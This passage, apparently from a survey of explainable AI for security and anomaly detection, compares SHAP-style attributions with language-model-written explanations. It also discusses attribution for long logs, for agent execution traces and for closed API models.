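Attributions can expose a bad reason that a fluent explanation would hide. Asked to explain an alert from the detector that relied on each connection's start time, a language model would probably write about the suspicious server, because that sounds sensible. An attribution would show the start time, however odd it looked. Developers who have only written explanations could also easily miss a shortcut such as "QQSV".

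Some tools try to combine attributions with written explanations by giving the attribution scores to a language model. *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs* (2025) does this for attacks that flood a network with traffic. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for bank accounts used to move stolen money. The system calculates SHAP values for 280 features, passes the ten largest to a language model, and instructs the model to name the features behind each warning sign. An analyst can then compare the text with the scores.

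A written explanation can leave out features that together contribute more to the model's output than the ones it includes. If it covers only the ten features with the largest scores, which add up to 2.0, and each of the other 270 features has a score of 0.01, the omitted features contribute 2.7 in total.

*NLLog* (2026) puts the scores closer to the evidence, so the analyst can read what happened and see how it affected the model in the same place. The system rewrites log entries as plain sentences and divides the SHAP values among them. It then lists up to 15 sentences, each with an arrow showing whether it made the log look more or less suspicious.

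Written explanations may also make unreliable predictions harder to recognise. Lukassen and colleagues tested this by corrupting the input data for predictions of a household's electricity use, again with language models as the judges. The judges recognised 30% of the unreliable predictions when they had only the data and SHAP scores, but only 15% when they also had a written explanation. The explanations described the scores accurately, but the predictions were based on false data. A separate warning that the input is unusual might help more than a better-written explanation.

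### Long inputs, agents and closed models

Token scores become harder to use as inputs grow. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores spread over thousands of tokens are often difficult to interpret. Scores for long inputs are also slow to calculate. For a log of 50,000 tokens, occlusion needs 50,001 runs of the model, which takes about 83 minutes at a tenth of a second each. Dividing the log into 500 sections and removing one at a time takes less than a minute. But logs are repetitive, and if the same suspicious command appears in two sections, removing either one may change nothing, as with the two calls to `gets`.

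Agents such as the Companion are harder to explain because they make many decisions before the final answer. Token scores for the word "malicious" might highlight the malware's name in the Companion's notes, but they wouldn't show that the Companion had earlier mistaken background reading for something found on the computer. A record of each step would show that the name came from the alert text and not from a search of the computer. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes calls for explanations based on such records.

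Chaduvula and colleagues compared the two approaches. SHAP and LIME ranked features similarly for single predictions, but they couldn't locate the failure in a particular agent's run. A language model reviewing the records could identify problems such as an agent losing track of its progress, which was 2.7 times as common in failed runs. The comparison favours the records, because the attributions scored broad features of a run, such as whether the agent recovered from errors, so they couldn't identify a single step.

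*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) adapts attribution to agents by ranking whole messages, search results and stored memories according to how much each contributed to an agent's behaviour. An analyst could test such a ranking by removing one search result and running the agent again. The test would need several runs, because the agent might take different steps or change its answer by chance.

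Many of the strongest language models are closed, so customers can use only black-box attribution methods such as occlusion. If the API returns only text, the tool has to repeat each request many times and count how often the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a test for written reasoning that also works through an API. It estimates whether each step is necessary or sufficient for the answer. An analyst can check linked evidence, such as a log entry, without access to the model that found it.
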